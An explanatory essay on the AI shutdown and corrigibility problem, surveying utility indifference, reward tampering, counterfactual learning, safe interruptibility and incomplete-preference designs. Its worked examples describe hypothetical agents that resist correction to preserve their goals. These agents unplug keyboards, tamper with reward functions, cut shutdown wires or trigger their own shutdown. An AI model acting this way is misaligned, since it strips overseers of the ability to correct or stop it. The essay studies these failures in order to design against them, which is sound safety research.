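A realistic agent refuses good changes to its goals as well as bad ones. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers take care to counteract the tendency. The reasoning is that an agent's later actions will serve whatever reward function it has then. If it plans equally well either way, actions chosen to serve a different function can't score higher under the present function than actions chosen to serve the present one, and will usually score lower. An agent that judges the future by its present function therefore expects to do best by keeping it.

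This argument applies only to an agent that foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and scores the result by its present function. It doesn't apply to the ignorant agent, which lacks that foresight, or to the hedonistic agent, which doesn't score the result by its present function. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions. An agent vulnerable to blackmail, for instance, might gain by visibly acquiring a strong aversion to giving in.

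Suppose a household robot has a reward function that gives 10 for an afternoon of tidying and nothing for anything else. Its owner is about to type a command that replaces this function with one that gives 6 for an afternoon of cooking. The robot can leave the keyboard alone, unplug it, or type its own command to install a function that gives 20 for standing still. All three functions subtract 0.1 if the robot touches the keyboard.

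| What the robot does | By the function it will have | By its present function, foreseeing the change | By its present function, ignoring the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the keyboard alone | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Unplugs the keyboard | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Installs the easy function | 19.9 | −0.1 | 9.9 |

If the robot scores the future by the reward function it will have then, it steers itself towards the easy goal. If it uses its present function and foresees the change, it unplugs the keyboard. The owner can't correct it in either case. Different rewards could make one of these robots cooperate, but not for a good reason. If cooking gave a reward of 30, the robot that uses its future function would welcome the owner's command, but it would also be willing to type the command itself before she had decided whether she wanted a cook.

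A realistic agent may resist learning for the same reason. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that if learning works by altering the agent's initial reward function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers the reward the agent expects.

### Agents that ignore later changes

In the last column of the table, the robot expects to spend the afternoon tidying no matter what anyone types, so it has no reason to touch the keyboard. The owner types her command and the robot starts cooking. An ignorant agent reasons this way. Its indifference was a hazard before, but Everitt and colleagues use it as a design principle in their work on reward tampering. They say an agent tampers when it influences its reward function in a way that breaks the conditions under which the user expects that function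 to match the intended one.

In one example, an agent in a gridworld can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each rock or each diamond between −1 and +1.

An optimal standard agent makes rocks and diamonds each worth +1 and collects both. A current-reward agent that accounts for later changes avoids the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers rocks. One that ignores later changes makes no effort to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

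Everitt and colleagues call these two current-reward agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to abandon one's earlier plans. The considering agent plans backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do there under each reward function it might have, uses this to work out what it would do at the step before, and so on back to the present. The ignoring agent finds the best plan for its present function, takes the first action, and plans again with whatever function it has at the next step. It never needs to predict its future reward functions. (Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents trained with Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may naturally take account of them.)

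Under two assumptions, an ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not the agent's later reward functions. If other people can see the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For a considering agent, Everitt and colleagues add the assumption that its reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change its function to learn from the user's reaction. Under all three assumptions, a considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

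### What it costs to ignore them

An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function when planning neither steers nor resists them, but it makes plans that it won't carry out. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area, then receive a correction and push them out again to make room for diamonds.

The waste can amount to sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose a robot starts the day with a function that gives 10 for a finished bookshelf, and at noon its owner will replace it with one that gives 10 for a finished table. Each takes a whole day to build, and both functions subtract 1 for every half-day of work. The robot ignores the coming change and works on the bookshelf all morning. At noon there isn't enough time left to build a table, so it stops with a score of −1 by either function. Resting all day would have scored 0 by both. If the robot could have kept its first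 function by unplugging the keyboard, both functions are candidates, and it has sacrificed reward with certainty as Armstrong and colleagues define it.

A considering robot would unplug the keyboard if it could and otherwise rest, so it would not waste the morning. The ignoring robot therefore meets two of the three requirements for safety and fails the third. The considering robot avoids this particular waste by giving up openness to correction. How much the waste matters depends on how often the goal changes. A single correction early in a robot's life may waste very little work, but a robot whose reward function changed with every answer it received would leave a lot of work half finished.

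An agent that is indifferent to correction also has no reason to seek it. The ignoring agent in the gridworld is corrected because the user stands on the direct route to the objects. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks for the rest of its run. It also wouldn't protect its reward function from accidental changes or changes made by a stranger. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function from accidents or lets the user change it.

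The agent may also block a correction without meaning to. A robot rewarded for tidying might unplug the keyboard needed to correct it, just to clear away a loose cable. Ignoring changes to its reward function also doesn't remove the robot's incentive to resist being switched off, because it can still predict that it won't do any tidying without power.

A current-reward agent can also lack a reason to learn, as the agent in *Cake, or death!* does when it judges by its present even mix of reward functions. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that holds the present learning process fixed instead of the present reward function. The agent predicts what that process would conclude in each possible future and scores that future by the predicted conclusion. Under this rule, the cake-or-death agent asks its programmer which reward function is correct. Programmers can easily lose this benefit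 by mistake if they have the agent score simulated futures by its best guess from the evidence so far, because the agent then ignores its own later learning.

If the learning process is riggable, however, the agent again has a reason to steer it, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable process with an agent that ignores any later change to the process. The combination would help with the robot that is 99.9% sure its owner is wrong to stop it. The owner could replace the robot's learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, and then edit that function directly. The robot would have no reason to prevent this, though it could still waste work when she replaced the process, but not every time it learned something.

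### Naive and sophisticated choice

Economists have studied a similar problem in people whose tastes change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Suppose a man gives today's pleasures a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.4. On Monday he expects a choice between a treat worth 10 on Tuesday and one worth 13 on Wednesday. He values these at 5 and 5.2, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday he values them at 10 and 6.5, so he takes Tuesday's treat instead.

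Strotz shows that such a person will keep to every plan only if his discounting has the form

λ(t) = k^t

where λ(t) is the weight given to a pleasure t days away and k is a constant. Otherwise, a person who doesn't foresee the conflict keeps making plans and abandoning them. Strotz calls him a spendthrift. Someone who does foresee it can bind himself in advance, which Strotz calls precommitment, or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which he calls consistent planning. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

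Later writers call people "naive" if they don't foresee the conflict and "sophisticated" if they do. Peter Hammond's "Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice" (1976) illustrates the difference with a potential addict whose first choice is to try a drug and then stop, whose second is never to try it, and whose last is to become addicted. Once he has tried it, he will prefer to keep taking it. A naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated chooser foresees this and never tries it.

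The ignoring agent plans like a naive chooser, the considering agent's backward reasoning is a form of sophisticated choice, and unplugging the keyboard is precommitment. Like a naive chooser, the ignoring agent can be led into trades that lose it money. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* treats vulnerability to Dutch books, which are sets of bets or trades that guarantee a loss, as a problem that consistent plans can mitigate. A trader who knew the owner's plans could sell the ignoring robot timber for a bookshelf in the morning and buy it back for very little in the afternoon.

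But unlike the naive chooser, the ignoring agent need not have a false belief about what it will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that correctly includes self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function. It would know that its owner was about to change its goal, but would not use that knowledge when scoring its options. Strotz sees nothing plainly irrational in a conflict between one's present and future selves, but thinks that a rational person must take it into account. Designers of the ignoring agent deliberately make it irrational by that standard.

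The cause of the change is also different. In Strotz's model, the discount function moves forward with time regardless of what the person does, whereas a learning agent's actions help determine its next reward function, as an addict's first dose helps determine his later tastes. Unlike the consumer or the addict, the agent also has an owner who is entitled to change its reward function.

Strotz compares a person whose preferences change over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate until he dies and the next takes over. He finds no neutral point of view from which to choose between the brothers. A rule that always serves the person's initial preferences faces the same difficulty. An owner who corrects a robot's mistaken goal does have a point of view from which to choose between the old goal and the new one, because she wanted the new one all along. If a thief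 types the command, the old goal deserves protection, but a robot that ignores future changes to its goal when it plans will let the thief change it just as it lets the owner.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends another way of choosing, which he calls resolute. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later carries it out because he adopted it, even if he would otherwise prefer something else by then. By choosing this way, the potential addict could try the drug and then stop as planned.

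Resolute choice can do better than foresight. Suppose a robot will have a tidying function in the morning and a cooking function in the afternoon, and can't prevent the change. In the morning it can lay out ingredients, which scores −1 on the tidying function and +3 on the cooking function. In the afternoon it can clear the table, which scores −1 on the cooking function and +3 on the tidying function. A resolute robot plans in the morning to do both and keeps to the plan, so it gains 2 on each function. A sophisticated robot does neither, because it foresees that by the afternoon it will have no reason to clear the table. It ends up worse off by both functions, even though it predicted its own behaviour correctly.

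The robot gains by being resolute because what it does under each reward function can raise its score by the other. A correction usually brings no such gain by the old function. When the owner replaces tidying with cooking because tidying was a mistake, a robot that still scores plans by the tidying function has no reason to adopt one that accepts the change, unless the designers compensate it. If it instead resolved to tidy all day and kept to that plan after noon, installing the new reward function would not change what it did.

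## Counterfactual learning, indifference and deliberate disbelief

Designers can keep the usual rule for choosing actions and change the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by steering its learning or blocking a correction. One way is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent's actions can't change what people would have said in that case.

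### What the owner would have said

An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can put its own reward function there. If the agent must instead follow an hour-old message, nobody can correct it. Armstrong and colleagues add a third instruction: maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it has no reason to, because doing so would give it no information about the message that would otherwise have been there.

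This works for any learning process ρ, however easy it is to rig. The designers choose a default policy π₀ and define, for each environment μ,

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The first factor is the probability that the default policy would produce the complete history h in that environment. The second is the probability that ρ would give to the reward function R after that history. The formula does not include the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable, and the agent never sacrifices reward with certainty.

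Suppose the child choosing a career is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". If the default policy is to ask the mother, the formula gives R_B probability 1, and the child goes into banking without asking anyone. (The comparison robot in the gridworld learned this way.) If the default is to ask the father, the child becomes a doctor. If the default is to choose a parent by tossing a coin, the child ends up with an even mix of the two reward functions, whatever its parents actually tell it.

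Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to their agent that gathers rocks and diamonds. Their default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user corrects reward functions, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. They see an advantage over treating the reward as a hidden fact, because the agent can learn from experience how people respond, and designers don't have to specify how people's behaviour reflects what they want. But this is reliable only if people would respond by the same rules under the default policy as they do in the actual world, and the calculation can take a lot of computing power.

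The owner also loses some control. In the household robot example, she can replace the robot's reward function, R_1, with R_2 by typing a command. Suppose the default policy is to stand in the hall all day, and she would then type the command with probability 0.1. The robot's expected reward function is 0.9 × R_1 + 0.1 × R_2 whatever it does, so it has no reason to unplug the keyboard or hide a broken vase. But if it breaks the vase and she types the command, that doesn't by itself give the robot R_2. Her command is only evidence about what she would have typed if the robot had stood in the hall, and the broken vase is irrelevant to that because the robot would never have touched it. Everitt and colleagues accept that such an agent may therefore ignore a real correction.

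### Shifting the rewards

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair for riggable processes. After each action, it adds a correction to whatever reward function the agent learns, so that the expected reward function stays where it was. For an agent that acts only once, the correction after action a is

T(a) = e − Σ_o P(o | a) × e(a o)

where e is the expected reward function under the default policy, and e(a o) is the one that the original process would give after action a and observation o. For longer histories, the designers repeat the step at every turn.

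If the default for the child with the predictable parents is to ask the mother, then e is R_B, and the correction for asking the father is R_B − R_D. Adding this correction to R_D gives R_B, so the child gets the banker's reward function from either parent.

The repair can also produce goals that nobody specified. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, one action fixes the reward function, and another makes an observation determine whether the agent gets that function or a second one. Suppose the household robot gets the function R_tidy if it doesn't ask its owner anything. If it asks, she is equally likely to say "tidy" or "cook", and the robot gets R_tidy or R_cook accordingly. An afternoon of tidying scores 10 under R_tidy, an afternoon of cooking scores 6 under R_cook, and the wrong chore scores 0. If the default is not to ask, the correction after asking is ½R_tidy − ½R_cook.

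| Her answer | Corrected reward function | Score for tidying | Score for cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy" | (3/2)R_tidy − (1/2)R_cook | 15 | −3 |
| "Cook" | (1/2)R_tidy + (1/2)R_cook | 5 | 3 |

The robot no longer has a reason to avoid the question, because asking is worth (15 + 5) / 2 = 10, the same as not asking. But it tidies even when she tells it to cook.

If the default is to ask, her answers need no correction, and a robot that doesn't ask has an even mix of the two functions. Asking is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 and not asking is worth 5, so the robot asks and does as she says. With the same algebra, the choice of default therefore determines whether the robot ignores or obeys its owner. Under either default, the algebra only makes the process unriggable, so it still allows the kind of manipulation in the chess example, where the agent swaps its reward functions and then loses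 on purpose.

### The robot with the wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tests several designs on one example. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Half the guests are old enough, and judging by looks is right two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or check the guest's ID, which always gives the right answer but lowers the robot's reward by 1. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the guest's ID. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1 unit of reward.

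Later, the same robot works at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a drink to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

A guest who looks too young really is too young with probability 2/3, so if the robot gives that guest a wristband, a human catches the mistake with probability 2/300. If that happens, the robot loses 1 and sells nothing. Otherwise it sells a drink, so giving the wristband is worth 298/300 − 2/300, or about 0.987. Refusing is worth 0, because if a human finds that the guest is old enough, the penalty cancels out the later sale. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband and earns 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gave wristbands only to guests who looked old enough.

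The simplest remedy is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a policy counterfactual. The designers reward each drink by whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, rather than by whether the guest has one. That depends only on whether the guest is old enough, which the robot can't change. Checking every ID would be a poor policy, since each check lowers the reward by 1, but the designers use it only to define the reward, and the robot doesn't have to follow it.

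At the bar, however, the robot now relies on its own estimate of a guest's age. If staff took wristbands away from drunk guests, the robot would keep serving those who looked old enough. It also depends on a correct model of what an ID check would have revealed. Any teenagers with convincing fake IDs would have received wristbands under the default policy, so the robot earns reward for serving them.

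Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a causal counterfactual to let people keep control through the wristbands. If a human has checked the guest, a drink now earns 1 if the guest has a valid ID and loses 1 if not. If no human has checked, the drink earns 0. The robot's actions at the door don't affect the guest's age or the chance of a human check, so extra wristbands no longer increase its reward.

The robot at the bar usually doesn't know whether a human has checked a particular guest. But if a human had found a guest to be too young, the human would have taken the guest's wristband away. Serving a guest with a wristband can therefore gain reward but can't lose any. Similarly, serving a guest without a wristband can only lose reward. So the robot still serves exactly the guests who have wristbands.

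This table compares the designs for a guest who looks too young:

| What the drinks reward depends on | Value of giving a wristband | Value of refusing one | Whom the robot serves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a wristband | 0.987 | 0 | Guests with a wristband |
| The policy counterfactual | −0.007 | 0 | Guests who are probably old enough |
| The causal counterfactual | −0.003 | 0 | Guests with a wristband |

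In general, suppose the designers want the agent to pursue R_1 if an event X happens and R_0 if it doesn't. They look for two substitute events, Y_1 and Y_0, whose probabilities the agent can't change, and define the reward as R_1 when Y_1 happens and R_0 when Y_0 happens. Y_1 must never be more probable than the lowest probability the agent could give to X, and the same must hold for Y_0 and the absence of X. So once X is certain, Y_0 is impossible and only R_1 matters. Each substitute must also be statistically independent of the reward attached to it, and the agent must never be able to rule out both.

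These conditions are hard to meet. If the robot could see that no human had checked a guest, serving that guest would bring no reward or penalty, so the robot would have no reason to serve or refuse them. The rewards also shrink, because humans check so few guests. A drink for a guest with a wristband is now worth less than 0.01 on average, so if pouring it carried a penalty of 0.02, the robot would stop serving unless the designers scaled up the reward.

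### Paying the agent to accept a change

Designers can also let people change the reward function and compensate the agent for the change. In an early proposal, *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives people don't fully know, and a person ready to detonate explosives if it turns against them. The AI has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing that reason by making the AI indifferent.

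If the agent expects 5 from its old reward function and only 2 from the new one, the designers pay it 3 at the switch. If it expects 8 from the new one, they deduct 3. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the payment as

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

where V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from the old function R after the history h, and V(R′, h) is what it does expect from the new function R′.

In the earlier example, a robot's owner is about to replace its tidying function, worth 10, with a cooking function worth 6. The robot could unplug the keyboard or install an easy function that gives 20 for standing still, but touching the keyboard reduces its reward by 0.1. With compensation, leaving the keyboard alone is worth 6 + 4 = 10. Unplugging it is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and installing the easy function is worth 20 − 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 because the designers deduct the extra 10, so the robot leaves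 the keyboard alone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward function before the change and for the new one afterwards. They also treat the wristband robot's move from the door to the bar as a change of reward. The compensating reward cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from handing out extra wristbands, so at the door the robot gives them only to guests who look old enough. At the bar, it serves anyone wearing one.

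But an agent that acts optimally by the old function until the last moment doesn't prepare for the new one. Even with compensation, the robot whose owner will ask for a table at noon still works on a bookshelf all morning. Both functions give its day a score of −1, while resting would have scored 0. With compensation, the robot counts 8 units, the value of the bookshelf it would have finished. So compensation doesn't prevent the robot from sacrificing reward with certainty, as judged by the two functions the owner cares about.

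The compensatory reward also has to match what the agent itself expects. If the designers calculate that the old function is worth 5 but the agent expects 7 from it, a compensatory reward of 3 leaves the agent 2 units short, and it will give up as much as 2 units to prevent the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that designers must use the agent's own model of the world for these methods, even where it is wrong. They also warn that compensatory rewards are unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting them from its own program. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new function as a possible remedy.

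### The wire and the coin

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for an agent with a switch that changes its goal. The agent should want to keep the switch working, should not want to stop people from pressing it, and should not want to cause them to press it. Compensation is meant to satisfy the last two requirements. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that it does not satisfy the first.

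In their model, an agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. U_N is its normal reward function, and U_S is one that rewards it for shutting down properly. If they press the button, the agent scores U_S plus a payment that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The programmers can't set one payment at the start, because an agent that began indifferent and then won the lottery, for instance, would have more to lose by shutting down. With the payment adjusted to each action, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, namely E[U_N | not pressed, a]. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the payment doesn't depend on its second action. But U_S no longer affects its choice of a first action.

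Suppose the agent runs a crane on a building site, and a wire connects the shutdown button to the crane. The agent's normal work is worth 5, and it could gain another 0.01 by cutting the wire and using the copper. If someone presses the button and the crane keeps moving, U_S gives −1,000.

| | Keep the wire | Cut the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses the button | 5 | 5.01 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
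| Payment | 5 | 1,005.01 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 5 | 5.01 |

The agent cuts the wire because its compensation makes up for the damage this does to the shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that it will always make such a trade, however small the gain and however bad the failed shutdown. In their example, the agent writes new software for heavy machinery and will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button. Designers could add a penalty for cutting wires, but Soares and colleagues consider penalties generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still has a reason to get around its programmers will look for ways that the penalties don't cover.

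Their agent may also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the payment gives the agent 10 after tails as well. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". They add that an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to acting destructively after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

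An agent that receives Armstrong and O'Rourke's payment doesn't gain from the arm, since the designers calculate that payment from the whole history, including the coin. After tails, the expected reward under the old function is 0, so they have nothing to compensate. The agent expects 5 with or without the arm. It would still cut the wire, because it acts optimally by its old reward function until the change. Soares and colleagues mention another version of Armstrong's method that does make the agent protect its shutdown behaviour but also leads it to take bad gambles.

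It isn't obvious how much effort an agent should put into protecting its switch. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to protect it above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Designers could set the amount of effort in advance by having the agent choose its first action as if somebody would press the button with a fixed probability p, whatever the true probability was. With p at 0.01, keeping the crane's wire is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, while cutting it is worth 0.99 × 5.01 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5.04, so the agent keeps the wire. It still has no reason to make a press more or less likely, because its actions don't change p.

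To rule out the mechanical arm as well, the agent has to calculate as if the press were unconnected with the coin. Someone still has to choose p. The agent lets the switch decay if p is too low, and neglects its work to look after the switch if p is too high.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give up indifference and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent that valued shutdown too highly might do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. An agent that can reach its own button has no need to provoke anyone, but it also has no reason to do any work first. The danger remains for an agent that is useful because it can't reach the button.

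### Acting as if an event could not happen

The indifferent agent in the shutdown model chooses its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this a method of its own, which they call effective disbelief. The designers pick an event Z and have the agent behave as if Z could never happen. Let I_Z(h) be 1 if Z happens in the complete history h and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that really disbelieved in Z would give a policy the value

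V_not-Z(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × (1 − I_Z(h)) × R(h) / P(not Z)

It leaves out every history in which Z happens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

Now take an agent with ordinary beliefs, and give it a constant reward c whenever Z happens:

R′(h) = I_Z(h) × c + (1 − I_Z(h)) × R(h)

For this agent, the value of a policy is

V′(π) = c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V_not-Z(π)

If the agent can't change the probability of Z, then P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every policy. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order and behave the same way.

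The method also works on the wristband robot. Let Z be the event that no human checks the guest. The robot then acts as if a human always checks. If it gives a wristband to a guest who looks too young, it expects to lose 1 with probability 2/3 and to sell a drink with probability 1/3, so giving the wristband is worth −1/3, while refusing is worth 0.

Such an agent would accept some terrible bets. Suppose Z is the event that a fair coin lands heads, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 0.01 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. By its original reward function, the bet loses about 500 on average. An agent that disbelieves in heads expects to win 0.01. An agent with the constant reward expects to gain 0.005, because after heads it gets c no matter how much it has lost. Both would accept the bet at any odds.

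If the agent really believes that the coin can't land heads, the belief is a bad one, because the agent has no evidence for it. Nor could the agent correct the belief after seeing heads, since Bayes's rule is undefined for an observation that had probability 0. But the agent with the constant reward correctly believes that heads is 50% likely and maximises the expected value of one fixed reward function, so it satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory. No bet would distinguish the two agents.

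Designers have good reason to prefer the version with the constant reward, because the agent's model of the world stays accurate and it can still learn from whatever happens. The agent is then coherent, but the bet is still not a good one for its owner if she will have to pay the 1,000. After heads, every action is worth c to the agent, so it has no reason to avoid doing damage. Disbelief is therefore reasonable only where the owner doesn't mind what the agent does to her interests in the case it ignores, or where something else protects them. A shutdown button, for instance, would need a separate mechanism that took over as soon as somebody pressed it.

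The method also shares a weakness with unriggable learning. Suppose a machine presses a button when a coin lands heads, and the agent can rewire it to press on tails instead. If the agent scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and acts as if the button won't be pressed, it expects 0 with the original wiring and 10 after rewiring. The probability of a press is one half either way, but rewiring lets the agent choose which outcome its calculation leaves out. The random ID check is a safer choice of event because the robot can't influence which guests the humans pick.

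### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to resist correction without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it. If we ignore the time spent walking, each attempt to fetch a box is worth only 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns teach the robot to stay indoors, even though fetching boxes is the more important task.

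Orseau and Armstrong solve part of this problem by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so that stopping looks to the agent like its own decision. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning evaluates the situation that an action leads to using the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. So if an interruption forces the agent to take a worthless action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the previous action, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions. Sarsa isn't, but a simple modification makes it so.

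Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the modification as another compensatory reward. At each interruption, the designers add a reward for Sarsa equal to the estimated value of the action it would have taken minus that of the action it had to take. For Q-learning, this reward is always zero.

The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes, because if people always stopped the robot at the same spot, it would never find out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each request for an interruption fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, so the button is least reliable at the start, when the robot has learned little.

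The interruptible robot is also making a mistake by the standard of its own reward function. If it will keep getting shut down in the rain, it earns 0.5 for each attempt outside when it could earn 0.6 indoors. The designers accept this loss so that people can intervene without teaching the robot to avoid interruptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that Orseau and Armstrong define interruptibility by how the agent acts and don't specify what it has a reason to do. A robot that ignores interruptions has no reason to disable the button to prevent them, but it might still use the button for spare parts, just as the indifferent agent cuts the wire.

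### Blocking one route of influence

A more selective design lets the agent affect something but not use it as a means to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call the parts of the world that need this protection "delicate". In their example, a person is standing on a short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past rather than take a longer path.

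Suppose the short path is worth 10 when it is clear and 0 when the person is on it, and the long path is worth 6. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates what each plan would earn if the person stayed on the short path whatever the agent did. Barging and then taking the short path is worth 0 under this calculation, so the agent takes the long path. The same method could protect a person's answers to the agent's questions. The agent would calculate its reward as if its behaviour had no effect on what the person said, which is very close to counterfactual learning.

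But the agent also loses nothing by moving the person. It would barge past them if that saved a little time on the way to the long path, because in its calculation the person never falls into the river. Unless another part of the objective covers the harm, the design protects people from being used by the agent, but not from being harmed because they are in its way.

### Choosing the default

To hold the person's position fixed, designers have to decide where the person would have been. Counterfactual learning requires a similar decision about the agent's own behaviour, which is harder than the envelope example suggests. If nobody had turned the agent on, its owner couldn't have seen what it does well or badly. She might have written nothing, or left a note asking someone to repair it. Any message she left would be free of the agent's influence but contain little useful guidance.

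A default policy of asking her an honest question would produce a better answer. But the designers must specify what counts as an honest question, including how the agent may word it and what it must tell her first. If they get this wrong, the agent will pursue the answer that a misleading question would have produced.

The default world also diverges from the actual one over time. After a robot has run a household for a year, its owner may have different furniture, habits and opinions about robots. It is hard to predict what she would have wanted if the robot had done nothing that year, and she may no longer care. She also can't easily correct the robot's estimate, because nobody ever observes what she would have said. She can tell it what she wants now, but it will treat her words as evidence about what she would have wanted if it had done nothing.

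## Incomplete preferences and pessimism

Counterfactual learning and indifference change what the agent is rewarded for, but the agent still maximises expected utility. Other designs abandon part of the expected utility framework. The most developed one drops completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries.

### Histories the agent does not compare

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. A history's length is the time until people shut the agent down. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

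Suppose a robot could wash five plates in a one-hour history, or eight or nine plates in a two-hour one. It always chooses nine plates over eight, but chooses at random between the one-hour history and either of the others. No utility function fits this pattern, because the one-hour history would need the same utility as both two-hour histories, which must have different utilities.

Thornley wants these gaps because of two theorems about agents with complete preferences, one of them by Soares and colleagues. If such an agent is indifferent between a short history and a long one, any improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent will prevent shutdown if it meets the conditions of Thornley's theorem and thinks it can do more good by staying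 on. Incomplete preferences avoid this result because no improvement to a long history, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

Real agents usually choose between lotteries in which several shutdown times are possible. Thornley gives them a dominance rule called Neutrality, which applies when options X and Y give positive probability to the same shutdown times. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each of those times, and likes X more given at least one, it chooses X.

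In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on making early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late.

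This resembles the faulty argument for disarmament, which left out the effect of disarming on the chance of war. Thornley replies that such arguments fail because the person prefers the outcome that the burdensome act makes more likely. The neutral agent has no preference between two paperclips with late shutdown and one with early shutdown, so it isn't overlooking anything it cares about.

The rule also assumes that an agent won't give up something it cares about to shift probability between things it has no preference between. For example, someone who spins a wheel to choose her ice cream because she doesn't mind which flavour she gets won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. To show that a neutral agent never resists shutdown, Thornley also has to assume that resisting always requires the agent to give up something it cares about.

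Neutrality often doesn't settle which option to choose. For example, an investment that pays 3 later instead of 1 now is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, which adds up an option's expected utilities given each length and ignores how likely the option makes each length. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, and taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down, but it can have accurate beliefs, unlike an agent that disbelieves in shutdown.

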